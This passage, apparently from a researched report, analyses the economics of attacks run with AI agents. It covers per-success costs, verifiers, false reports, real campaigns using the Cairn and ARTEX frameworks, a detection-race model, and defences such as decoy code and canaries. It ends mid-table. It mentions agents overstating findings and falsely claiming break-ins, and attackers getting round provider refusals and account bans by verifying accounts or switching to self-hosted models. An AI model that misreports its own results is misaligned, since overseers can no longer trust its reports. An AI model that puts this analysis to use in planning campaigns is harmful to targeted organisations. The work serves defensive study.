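- The attacker needs a model that will cooperate. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 9% to 87% after the researchers' account passed a level of OpenAI's Trusted Verification, although they caution that other things may have changed between the tests. A provider that closes an attacker's account also forces them to spend time and money on getting another. Models that run on the attacker's own hardware avoid this problem but require buying or renting that hardware.
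- People may have to follow up on the results. Anthropic hired security professionals to check the flaws its agents reported before passing them on to developers, as Carlini and colleagues describe. Attackers need less polished reports, but they too lose time on false successes.
- Access still has to become money. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* explains that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves often need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. A mule is useful only once or twice before the bank starts to reverse the transfers. The supply of mules can therefore limit a thief's income more than the supply of passwords does.

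Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker spends $224 on tokens per break-in, as in the cryptography challenge. Building the agent costs $20,000, which adds $200 to each of 100 break-ins. Follow-up work adds $90 per break-in, for a total of $514. If only one break-in in five produces any money, the attacker spends $2,570 for each one that does, more than eleven times the original $224.

### How quickly the figures go out of date

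The token cost per success depends on three quantities, all of which change as models improve:

cost per success = tokens per run × price per token / success rate

If a new model uses half as many tokens, costs half as much per token and succeeds twice as often, each success costs an eighth as much. Irregular warns that a challenge costing $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests that evaluators repeat their tests regularly or publish token counts alongside dollar costs.

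Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful smart-contract exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models, in roughly six months. They conclude that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successful exploits for the same computing budget. That may be too optimistic for a search through thousands of contracts, because most of the money is spent on runs that find nothing, and a model that exploits flawed contracts faster doesn't necessarily stop any sooner on sound ones.

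Token counts only partly solve the problem, because the price per token varies so much. In AISI's study, a run that used all 50 million tokens cost less than $1.20 per million. Quantro's median of 308,000 tokens for $2.83 works out at about $9 per million. Prices differ between models, and providers often charge less when a model rereads text it has already processed.

Cheaper tokens also don't reduce an attacker's other expenses. In the invented example, a tenfold fall in token costs would cut the $224 to about $22, but each paying success would still cost about $1,560, only 39% less than before.

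## How does an attacker know which attempt worked?

If an agent succeeds in one run out of a hundred, the attacker still has to find that run. This is easy when the agent gives up in the failed runs, but it takes more work when the agent wrongly reports that it has broken in or found a flaw.

An attacker can easily identify which attempts worked by using a verifier, which is anything that shows without human judgement whether an attempt succeeded. Only some tasks come with a verifier.

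| Task | What the agent produces | What shows whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | A hidden string | Comparing it with the right answer |
| Get into an account | A password | Logging in |
| Exploit a known flaw in a program | A file or script | Running it on a copy of the program |
| Find a flaw by reading source code | A written argument | An expert, or a test that someone still has to build |

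Even a flag proves only that the agent obtained it. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar examined how models solved tasks on 54 practice websites. Half of the solutions departed from the intended path. On six of the sites, agents got the flag without any exploit, in one case by making an ordinary purchase. In some runs, the agent took the flag from the testing equipment instead of the target. An attacker wouldn't care how the agent got the data, but real targets have no testing equipment, so counting these runs overstates what the agent could do elsewhere.

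A suspected flaw in source code is much harder to confirm. *Ulysses* (2026) notes that a reported flaw may not be exploitable, and that even with a candidate exploit, it can be hard to tell whether it triggered the flaw. It estimates that about half of a sample of published security advisories included no proof that the flaw was exploitable.

### A hundred readings of the same code

The security researcher Sean Heelan published an early measurement of this problem in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), using OpenAI's o3, a model that is now long out of date. He had found by hand that the part of Linux that shares files over a network could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code containing this flaw, asked it to look for errors of that type, and told it to report nothing rather than something false. The model could only read the code,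 not run it.

Over 100 runs, Heelan counted 8 correct reports, 28 false reports and 66 runs that found no bug. About 22% of the reports were therefore correct. The three counts add up to 102, and he doesn't explain the difference.

At a success rate of 8%, 28 runs give a 90% chance of at least one correct report, but they would also produce about eight false ones. Heelan could recognise the correct reports because he already knew the answer, but an attacker would have to investigate about ten reports to find the two correct ones.

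Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code. It found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but the other reports included a similar, previously unknown flaw. He put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. Some reports from the first experiment had also shown that his own fix for the original flaw was incomplete. With so many false reports, he doubted that he would have read each one carefully enough to notice this.

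In a reply to a reader, Heelan wrote that 99% nonsense would not matter to someone with a way of verifying the results.

### Exploits that confirm themselves

Heelan's next experiment had such a verifier. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 that had to write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios with different protections and goals. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 solved four.

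QuickJS in this set-up could not normally open a network connection or start another program, so in some scenarios Heelan's test program waited for a connection that only a working exploit could cause. If the connection arrived, the exploit had worked, and nobody had to read the agent's explanation.

In the hardest scenario, the successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so he puts the true cost closer to $150. The extra $100 went to the other agents, which he ran because he didn't know beforehand which would succeed, but finding out afterwards cost almost nothing.

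Heelan argues that a verifier for this kind of search must be accurate, fast and able to run without human involvement. Exploit development on a private copy meets all three conditions. He considers his results less informative about moving through a live network. He also cautions that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox.

Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000, used automatic checking on a larger scale. Carlini and colleagues had each agent run the software to test suspected flaws and, if it found one, supply a demonstration that others could repeat. A second agent then judged whether the report was real and important before any human expert saw it.

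Most of the flaws in that project were memory errors, which are unusually easy to confirm. AddressSanitizer, a tool that monitors a program as it runs, stops the program when it misuses memory, so a demonstration can be checked by seeing whether it sets off the tool. Anthropic sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. That result is consistent with a false-report rate of up to about 2.7%.

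A real bug is not necessarily useful to an attacker, though. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its Firefox test cases were irrelevant to security. In a separate test, Opus 4.6 turned Firefox flaws it had found into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. An attacker therefore needs to verify the exploit as well as the bug.

### What checking adds to the bill

The agent in the earlier example costs $1 per run and succeeds 1% of the time, so each success costs $100 on average. If it also falsely claims success in another 20% of runs, a hundred runs produce an average of 21 claims, one of them true. At $25 per check, checking all 21 costs $525, which raises the average cost of a confirmed success to $625.

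In general, if c is the cost of a run, p the success rate, f the rate of false claims and v the cost of checking one claim,

cost per confirmed success = (c + (p + f) × v) / p

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Runs | Checks | Cost per confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $525 | $625 |
| A run costs 10 cents | $10 | $525 | $535 |
| The success rate doubles to 2% | $50 | $275 | $325 |
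| False claims fall to 2% of runs | $100 | $75 | $175 |
| A check costs 10 cents | $100 | $2 | $102 |

Making runs ten times cheaper saves only $90, because most of the money is spent on checking. Automating the check removes nearly all of the extra cost.

The $25 may be too low where experts do the checking. If the agents in the OpenBSD search had made false reports as often as o3 did, the thousand runs would have produced about 280 of them. Checking those at $200 of an expert's time each would have cost $56,000, nearly three times as much as the runs.

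Software developers have already faced a ratio like the one in the example. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The developers, rather than the people who ran the models, had to check more than 20 reports for every real flaw.

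Unlike a developer, an attacker can try every claimed exploit on the target, which saves the cost of a separate check but risks detection 21 times for each success. An attacker can also use a strict automatic test and discard every claim that fails it. If a nearly free test rejected every false claim but also half of the true ones, a confirmed success would cost about $200, still much less than $625. This option doesn't suit a developer who wants to fix every flaw, because the test would discard half of the real ones.

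### Why more runs can't make up for a bad check

Suppose instead that the automatic test passes every real success but also one false claim in ten. On average, one real success and two false claims will pass in every 100 runs. The chance that at least one claim passes in 100 runs is 95%. If the attacker acts on the first claim to pass, the chance that it is real is only one in three, whether the attacker makes 100 runs or a million.

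*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this limit applies to any search that keeps drawing answers until one passes an imperfect verifier. A larger budget raises the chance that some answer will pass, but it doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be correct.

Researchers tested this on two sets of short programming problems. Each problem came with a few tests, which served as the verifier, and a much larger hidden set, which showed whether a program was really correct. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the first tests but failed the hidden ones. For several models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, so no number of attempts could have brought those models up to GPT-4o's accuracy.

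The share of false successes also rose with the number of attempts allowed, because later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts if computing were free but accepting a wrong program did harm. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. When the harm was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. When the harm was low, some models could usefully make many more attempts, because their share of false successes rose more slowly.

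These experiments used old models and small problems, but the reasoning about the limit doesn't depend on either. The limit's effect on an attacker depends on whether the attacker can try again after a mistake. In the study, the search ended with the first program that passed. An attacker who tries a false exploit on a neglected server soon sees it fail and can go back for another. A bad verifier then means each success takes more effort, but it doesn't limit the chance of eventually succeeding. If the attack allows only one try, the limit applies in full.

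### How far have newer agents lifted the cap?

Running the code has made the biggest difference in telling real flaws from false reports. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that older models, such as GPT-4, produced too many false reports for wide use when engineers had them look for flaws by reading code. Newer agents can write a test for each suspected flaw, run it and drop the suspicion if nothing happens. In *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla's Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that this filters out false reports very reliably as long as there is a clear success condition.

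The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's public dashboard on flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. At that rate, confirming one real flaw takes 1.06 checks on average, compared with 4.5 in Heelan's first experiment and 21 in the invented example.

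The figure is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts as real both duplicates and bugs that developers don't intend to fix. Anthropic also prioritizes the most serious findings, so the reviewed flaws are not a random sample, and the rate could be lower among the other 31,590. Human review is still the limit on how fast Anthropic can report flaws.

Results can be much worse on well-tested software. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a report from Anthropic's Mythos that listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of work, his team agreed that one was a security flaw. Three were false and the other was an ordinary bug. If 94% of such findings were real, a result this bad would be extremely unlikely, even with only five findings. Developers had already found and fixed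 many flaws in curl, and when few real flaws remain, false reports make up a larger share of what an agent finds.

Testing a supposed flaw is more reliable than asking more agents whether it is real. Agarwal used more than 80 agents to look for flaws in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Ten agents reviewed one supposed flaw, which would have let an attacker learn about encrypted messages by altering them and comparing the software's responses. All ten endorsed it. Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and tried the attack, and the responses that should have differed if the flaw were real were identical. The reviewers had all made the same wrong assumption, and shared failures of this kind also limit repeated runs.

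Agents can also unanimously reject a real flaw. In the same project, they rejected one in an image-processing library because they thought triggering it would take a 174-megabyte file. Agarwal had another agent look for a smaller file, and it found a way to trigger the flaw with 4.8 kilobytes. Stroebl and colleagues regard wrongful rejections as a lesser problem because the search can continue, but more runs don't help if the reviewers reject the same flaw every time.

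Agents that review each other's work still save some effort. PentesterLab (2026) describes a bug-hunting system in which about 80% of the initial findings were false. Adding an agent to disprove them cut this to about 60%. If that agent rejected no real flaws, the number of checks needed per real flaw fell from 5 to 2.5. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report under review can bias an AI judge, and uses a working demonstration as the check where possible.

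Tests can also be wrong. In one of Agarwal's projects, a demonstration falsely indicated that a library leaked secret data because it was detecting a value it had calculated itself. The system described in *Antiproof* (2026) generates proofs of exploitability automatically, but it still relied on people to review its success conditions and test environments. For flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a website showing one customer another's records, someone first has to define what the software should allow.

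### Making the attacker's checks more expensive

Checking takes up most of an agent's time even when no person is involved. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 300 runs in which a model searched open-source programs for flaws. Testing a suspicion took 11.1 times as long as forming one, and testing used 73.8% of the total time. On average, an agent formed 32 suspicions per run, started testing 24 and abandoned 63% of those tests, completing about nine.

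Defenders can give agents more false suspicions to test. Zhang and colleagues added code that looked vulnerable but was harmless, because the dangerous part would run only if an input met a mathematical condition that no input can meet. The defender holds a secret that makes it easy to prove that the code is harmless, but an attacker who sees only the published code has to solve a very hard problem to be sure.

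With the same budget, five models found between 38.7% and 60.4% fewer real flaws in the programs with decoys than in the originals. Warning an agent about the decoys helped only a little. It still found 37.2% fewer real flaws than an agent that received the same warning but searched the original code. An agent that skipped everything that looked like a decoy would also have missed real flaws in similar code.

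The decoys slowed the programs by less than 1%. They work against attackers who search source code for new flaws, but they don't stop someone who already has a working exploit.

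## What happens when agents are run against many real targets?

In a real campaign, unlike in an evaluation, usually only the attacker knows how often the agents failed, because investigators tend to start from the victims. But in autumn 2026, one attacker left the agents' control panels open on the internet, where an outsider could count both the attempts and the successes. Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026), written for the security company NorForge, describes the campaign. Reuters broke the story on 19 October in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), and Claims Journal carried it the next day.

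### An attack on 1,200 online shops

The panels belonged to Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates several agents. The operator gives it a target and a goal. The agents post each discovery and planned next step on a shared board, and the operator can add hints. Cairn's developer, known online as le1xia0, denies building it for hacking.

From 25 September, a Chinese-speaking attacker directed the agents at e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The attacker seems to have wanted lasting access to shops and their payment systems, to make money from later. The instructions outlined the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The attacker seems to have fed in new tasks automatically.

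One typical task, which Fagerland translated, covered shops with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million. An automated browser had already confirmed that visitors could place orders at these shops, so the attacker had screened the targets for value before trying to hack them, though apparently not for weak security.

The figures below show roughly where the campaign stood by mid-October. The first four come from Claims Journal, and the last two are ratios of those.

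| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Sites tried | more than 1,200 |
| Companies breached | more than 100 |
| Cost of tokens | about $5,000, or $50 per success |
| Typical time for a successful intrusion | about 23 hours |
| Success rate | about 8% |
| Cost per site tried | about $4 |

The 8% is the number of companies breached divided by the number of sites tried. One company may own several sites, so the number of breached sites could be higher than the number of breached companies, and the number of companies tried could be lower than 1,200. Correcting for either would raise the rate, as would leaving out attempts that were still in progress. With this many sites, chance matters much less than how the attempts are counted, because 100 successes in 1,200 independent tries give a 95% interval of about 7% to 10%.

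The campaign also depended on running many attempts at once. If failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones, 1,200 attempts of 23 hours each would take more than three years to run one after another. The attacker finished them in about three weeks, which would mean running around 55 at a time on average.

The 8% is the success rate of whole Cairn projects, one per site, rather than of single runs. In each project, several agents shared findings and followed many paths, most of which could fail without ending the project. The figure is therefore closer to a pass@k with an unknown k.

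In one case, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main public application. They searched digital records for other systems connected to the company, found a control panel that anyone could reach, and spotted a subtle flaw in how it processed data. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server. A single short run would probably have ended at the main application.

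Another Cairn attack took even more persistence. Zeljka Zorz (2026) reports in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that agents got in through a previously unknown flaw in a medical-imaging application after a day of failed attempts. The application was a live system, but it was evidently still open to attack after those failures.

### What the open panels left unknown

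Fagerland found the panels by following up a September report from the Israeli company Gambit Security about a criminal campaign against online marketplaces. Gambit had recovered one of the attacker's servers, which held Cairn and two similar tools. Such tools often have web interfaces, so Fagerland looked for them with Shodan and Censys, search engines that index machines connected to the internet. Most of the interfaces required a login, but many Cairn panels did not.

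More than 20 of the open panels looked malicious. Fagerland linked 14 of these, with over 1,100 projects between them, to the attacker behind the shop campaign. Others belonged to different criminals. One had stolen many credit card details, and another had tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

The panels didn't show how many tokens the agents used, so the cost is an estimate. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) explains that NorForge assumed about $5 per project, including failed and interrupted ones, and a success rate of about 10%, which gives $50 per success. The $5,000 total looks like it comes from the same estimate, since 1,100 projects at $5 each would cost $5,500, so it doesn't independently confirm the $50. If the agents used three times as many tokens, each success cost about $150.

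Which model the agents used is also uncertain. *Dentro Cairn* (Fadda, 2026) notes that the evidence consists of the agents' names. One name combined Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model. Claude Code can run other companies' models, so Anthropic's own models may not have been used. If the agents did run on DeepSeek's model, the 8% is a poor guide to what the strongest models would achieve against the same shops.

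It is also uncertain how many of the reported successes were real. A project's record consists largely of what the agents wrote about their own work, and agents sometimes claim successes they haven't had. NorForge directly confirmed only some of the break-ins, for example by finding the attacker's access tools on the sites. If a quarter of the claims were false, the attacker breached about 75 companies at a cost of $67 each.

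Reuters identified victims from the panel data and contacted them. Deere, which makes farm equipment, said it had taken remedial action and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, a maker of home appliances, said the attack had reached only a separate site with product support information. The engine maker Cummins was still investigating a possible attack on a site that a supplier ran for it. Two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins, and the other victims didn't reply.

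Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took. The agents did collect passwords and access keys, and the open panels displayed hundreds of them. But when the researchers ran these through an automatic checking tool, it classed only 11% as valid. By that test, counting stolen credentials would overestimate the damage about ninefold.

The attacker's income is also unknown. Each success costs $50 in tokens, which even a modest payment for access to a shop would cover, but access to a product support page may be worth nothing.

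### Campaigns with a count of targets

*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Mirko Zorz, 2026) describes another campaign by Chinese-speaking attackers using Cairn. They gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations, a success rate of up to 53%. This is far above the 8% for the shops, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The recorded success rate may be higher because the attackers picked easier targets, spent more on each, or used a looser definition of success, since "access or data" covers a lot. Some failures may also be missing from the count. A true rate of 8% would mean that the attackers tried about 120 organisations and that about 100 failures went unrecorded.

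The third campaign is older and, unlike the first two, was for espionage. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that the attackers had used Claude Code. According to Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, and said it had around 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. If that means two to five, the success rate was between 7% and 17%.

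| Campaign | Targets tried | Breached | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops, 2026 | more than 1,200 sites | more than 100 companies | about 8% |
| Second Cairn campaign, 2026 | at least 19 organisations | 10 | up to 53% |
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | about 30 organisations | a small number | perhaps 7–17% |

People did more in the espionage campaign than in the attack on the shops. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. ThreatDown, a security vendor, points out that people also had to correct the model's mistakes, including overstated findings. Forrester concludes that the attack wasn't quite autonomous. Having to check results by hand makes it hard for an attacker to go from 30 targets to 1,200.

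### Campaigns known only by their successes

Many other reports give a number of victims but no number of attempts to set against it.

In August 2026, Gambit described Russian-speaking extortionists who had used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to break into seven organisations. In September it reported a spree in which agents helped to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. If each breach had cost $50 in tokens, as in the shop campaign, the attacker would have paid about a fifth of a cent per card. Nobody can work out a success rate from the 25 breaches, because the attacker might have tried 50 companies or 5,000.

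Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that a novice breached 14 companies with the help of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, so skill seems not to have been essential.

Paubox (2026), citing The Register, describes a more ambitious campaign in July 2026, in which agents run by suspected state-linked operators compromised 85 user accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records in four days. The operation then spread to suppliers and at least seven energy companies. Researchers called it near-autonomous.

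The largest number of successes came from a simpler method. TechNadu's *Threat Actors Leveraged Several Commercial AI Tools to Breach 600 FortiGate Firewalls* describes an attacker of low to medium skill who compromised 600 of these devices, which companies use to protect their networks. The attacker looked for management pages exposed to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords, without exploiting any new flaws. They used AI tools to help write scripts for exploring the networks behind the firewalls and to help analyse the configuration files they stole.

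Amazon, which investigated that campaign, found that the attacker gave up on well-defended systems and moved on to easier ones. This approach suits an attack on many targets as long as enough weak systems remain. The success rate hardly matters when each attempt costs almost nothing, since the attacker would have gained the same access by breaching 600 firewalls out of 6,000 or out of 600,000. However, a person directed the operation, so it is weaker evidence about autonomous agents than the shop campaign.

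The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers three campaigns that the security company TrendAI analysed, some autonomous and some only AI-assisted. The number of agents in the title reflects how the attacker divided up the work. It doesn't indicate how dangerous the operation was, because an attacker can run 44 agents without breaching any target.

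### Why field reports can mislead

Investigators can count failures only if they can see the attacker's activity. Fagerland saw it through the open panels. Anthropic saw it because the attackers were using its service. It spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them. An investigator called in by a victim sees one successful attack and has no record of the companies that the same agents failed to break into.

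Publicity makes this worse. Suppose ten attackers each try 100 companies. Nine breach none, and the tenth breaches 25. The nine failures would probably never make the news, while a full account of the tenth campaign would correctly give a success rate of 25%, even though the rate across all ten is 2.5%. Even the 8% for the shops comes from the most prolific attacker Fagerland found, so it may be higher than a typical attacker's rate.

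The attackers' carelessness may bias the figures in the other direction. Those behind the shop campaign left their panels open, and Fadilpašić's novice left large security holes in his own operation. More skilled attackers may succeed more often and be harder to observe. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the panels but assumed that state-sponsored groups know how to secure a dashboard. That assumption is reasonable but not always right. The operators of the July campaign were apparently linked to a state, yet the evidence for the campaign came from an archive of 1,395 files documenting it.

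The wording of a report can also make it unclear what was counted. *Brukte KI til å angripe 100 selskaper* (Knudsen, 2026) gives Gambit's headline figure of 100 companies "attacked" automatically, in a campaign that was still going on in early October. That could mean 100 attempts or 100 break-ins. Fagerland's panels had a related problem, because groups set different goals for their agents and so had different standards for a completed project.

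Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products or services, and such companies benefit commercially from frightening accounts of autonomous attackers. This may affect which facts they emphasise, though it doesn't make the accounts false. In the espionage case, for example, ThreatDown presents the attack as a structural shift and treats the model's errors as a short-term obstacle, whereas Forrester, an advisory firm, stresses how far the attack fell short of autonomy. Both were working from the account given by Anthropic, which sells the model that the attackers used.

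Reuters' work on the shop campaign is valuable because its reporters had no security product to sell, went through the panel data themselves and got confirmation from several victims. But they relied on the same panels as NorForge, so their review can't confirm all of the 100 or more break-ins.

None of these reports can show what would have happened without AI. Trying reused passwords on firewalls is an old technique, and an attacker with ordinary scripts might have compromised many of the same 600 devices. The case that AI made a real difference is stronger for the shops, where one attacker breached more than 100 companies in about three weeks. According to ThreatDown, the dozens of active ransomware groups combined have seldom carried out more than a few hundred attacks a month. The comparison is loose, since taking control of a web server is usually much less work than holding a whole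 company to ransom.

### How the rates compare with tests

In the tests described earlier, success rates on real or realistic targets range from far below 8% to far above it. GPT-5 exploited 0.07% of the smart contracts that Xiao and colleagues had it search, at a cost of $1,738 per exploited contract. On the laboratory websites of Wiz Research and Irregular, agents solved nine of the ten challenges for no more than $10 per success. The shops fall between these two results in both success rate and cost.

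Much of the difference probably comes from the targets. Every laboratory site had a flaw, while most of the smart contracts may have had none that GPT-5 could exploit. A shop also has more places to attack than a single program, since it may have extra software, forgotten control panels and suppliers' systems attached.

A score per flaw is hard to compare with a rate per site. Liu and colleagues' web tests look like the closest match, because the agent received only an address. GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of those tasks, about twice the rate for the shops. But the tasks covered 110 flaws in 15 applications, or about seven per application, and an attacker needs to exploit only one. If the agent had an independent 16.1% chance of exploiting each of seven flaws, it would get into about 71% of such applications.

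The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges start after the attacker has entered the network, which is where many of the successful attacks on the shops stopped. Because the ranges and the websites test different stages of an attack, a 60% success rate on a range doesn't contradict an 8% success rate on websites. An attacker who wants to take over a company's network has to get through both stages.

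The success rate on real sites is the share of sites with a weakness the agents can exploit, multiplied by the agents' success rate on those sites. The shop campaign measured only the overall rate, which was 8%. If the agents get into half of the vulnerable sites they try, about one shop in six was vulnerable. If they get into 90%, it was about one in eleven.

This affects how useful retrying the same shops would be. Suppose that each of the 100 successes was a different shop, that the other 1,100 shops haven't changed, and that a second try at a shop costs as much as the first. If the agents get into half of the vulnerable shops they try, a second pass would breach about 50 more, at roughly $92 each. If they get into 90%, it would breach only about 10 more, at roughly $460 each. In both cases the attacker would do better to spend the money on new shops of the same kind, at $50 per success.

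## When does detection stop further attempts?

An attacker who can retry without limit will almost certainly succeed eventually if p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is above zero. This holds in a resettable environment, where failures have no lasting effect. On a live system, the defender may notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out.

### A race between success and discovery

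A simple model needs only two numbers. Each run succeeds with probability p. After each failed run, the defender catches the attacker and shuts them out for good with probability d. If neither happens, the attacker tries again under the same conditions. The chance S of ever succeeding is the chance of succeeding on the first run, plus the chance of failing unnoticed and then succeeding later:

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × S

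Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + d − pd)

| Per-run success rate | d = 0 | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 20% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 51% | 21% | 10% |
| 30% | 100% | 98% | 90% | 68% | 46% |

When the agent's success rate per attempt and the share of failures the defender catches are both small, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught depends mainly on the ratio between the two. If the success rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a defender who caught 20% of failures has to catch about 40% to keep the attacker's chance near 21%.

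A bigger budget hardly helps an attacker whom the defender often catches. If each run has a 5% chance of success (p) and a 20% chance of detection (d), the attack lasts about four runs on average. An attacker who can afford only ten runs has a 19.5% chance of success, compared with 20.8% for one with unlimited money.

The average catch rate can mislead in the same way as the average success rate. Suppose half of all targets have no monitoring, and monitoring catches 40% of failures at the other half, so the average d is 20%. At a 5% success rate, a patient attacker will eventually break into every unmonitored target and 12% of the monitored ones. That is 56% of all targets, far more than the 21% that the formula gives for the average d.

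The model also assumes that the defender can act only after a failure, so an agent that never fails has a 100% chance of success whatever d is. To stop a reliable agent, the defender has to step in during the run. If the defender also stops 20% of the runs that would have succeeded, the attacker's overall chance of success falls only from 21% to 17% when p is 5%, but from 98% to 78% when p is 90%.

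Detection also has no effect on work the attacker does on a private copy of the software. Most published tests have no defenders, so they measure p with d set to zero.

### Many targets and few attempts at each

In this model, an attacker makes 1/p runs per success on average, whatever the value of d. At p = 5%, that is 20 runs. With a higher d, the attacker uses up more targets per success, about 1.2 when d is 1% and 4.8 when d is 20%. An attacker with thousands of similar targets can accept that. If they make only one run at each target, d makes no difference, because they would not return anyway.

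An October 2026 campaign that used ARTEX, an open-source program for security testing, shows how thinly an attacker can spread attempts. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains that the operator gives ARTEX a target and a goal. One agent then divides the goal into tasks, and other agents carry them out and record findings in a shared graph. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks.

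*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, attributes the October campaign to a China-linked group. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, and The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them. That is less than 4.5% of the targets, though there may have been other break-ins that CrowdStrike couldn't confirm.

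According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), attacks from one control server reached at least 14 countries in 11 days. Each defender could see only the attempts on its own systems. CrowdStrike saw much more because the server sometimes exposed the attackers' tools, target lists and records of the agents' work. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor a news article about it cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

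Defenders can recover some of this lost advantage by sharing warnings. Suppose p is 5%, each defender catches 20% of failures, and one catch in a hundred produces a warning that stops the whole campaign. The attacker then breaks into about 26 targets on average before the campaign ends. If one catch in ten produces such a warning, the average falls below three.

Public warnings have been slower. Todd reports in *FBI ARTEX Alert* that the FBI published an alert on 13 November about ARTEX campaigns that dated back to at least August. CrowdStrike published its report on 29 October, just after the 11 days of attacks it described. Security companies can warn their own customers sooner, but other organisations may learn of a campaign only after it is over.

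### Closing accounts and removing tools

The company that runs a model can sometimes see an attacker's attempts on every target at once. Anthropic had this view of the 2025 espionage campaign, though tracing it and banning the accounts took ten days. SecurityBrief US reports that Google disrupted several campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets.

Closing an account stops an attacker only if they have no other model to use. The attackers CrowdStrike described used DeepSeek along with another commercial model, and some capable models can run on an attacker's own hardware. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account. In that case, the victim had to notice the activity and stop it.

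Removing the attack program itself seems to have achieved little. ARTEX's developer took the original down from GitHub, a code-sharing site, in October, but copies kept circulating. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, counted by internet address, and that 90% of them first appeared after the removal. Some may belong to legitimate testers rather than attackers, but the new panels show that the program remained easy to get.

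### A test with traps

Security teams can make an agent easier to catch by planting canaries. A canary is a decoy account, file or credential that no legitimate user needs, so any attempt to access it raises an alert. Agents that search widely have many chances to trigger one.

Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (November 2026) describes a test of this idea. Tracebit ran AntiFox, a modified copy of ARTEX, in a replica of a company's Amazon cloud account. The agents began with limited permissions that an attacker could use to gain greater permissions or reach protected data.

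Without traps, the agents reached one of these objectives in 58 of 60 runs. Tracebit then added nine traps, which it calls Context Bombs, alongside the real ways in. One was a fake security report that labelled vulnerable resources as decoys, so an agent that believed it would leave them alone. With all nine traps in place, the agents reached an objective in 11 of 59 runs and touched at least one canary in every run.

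| Model | Median time to first canary touch | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective, successful runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
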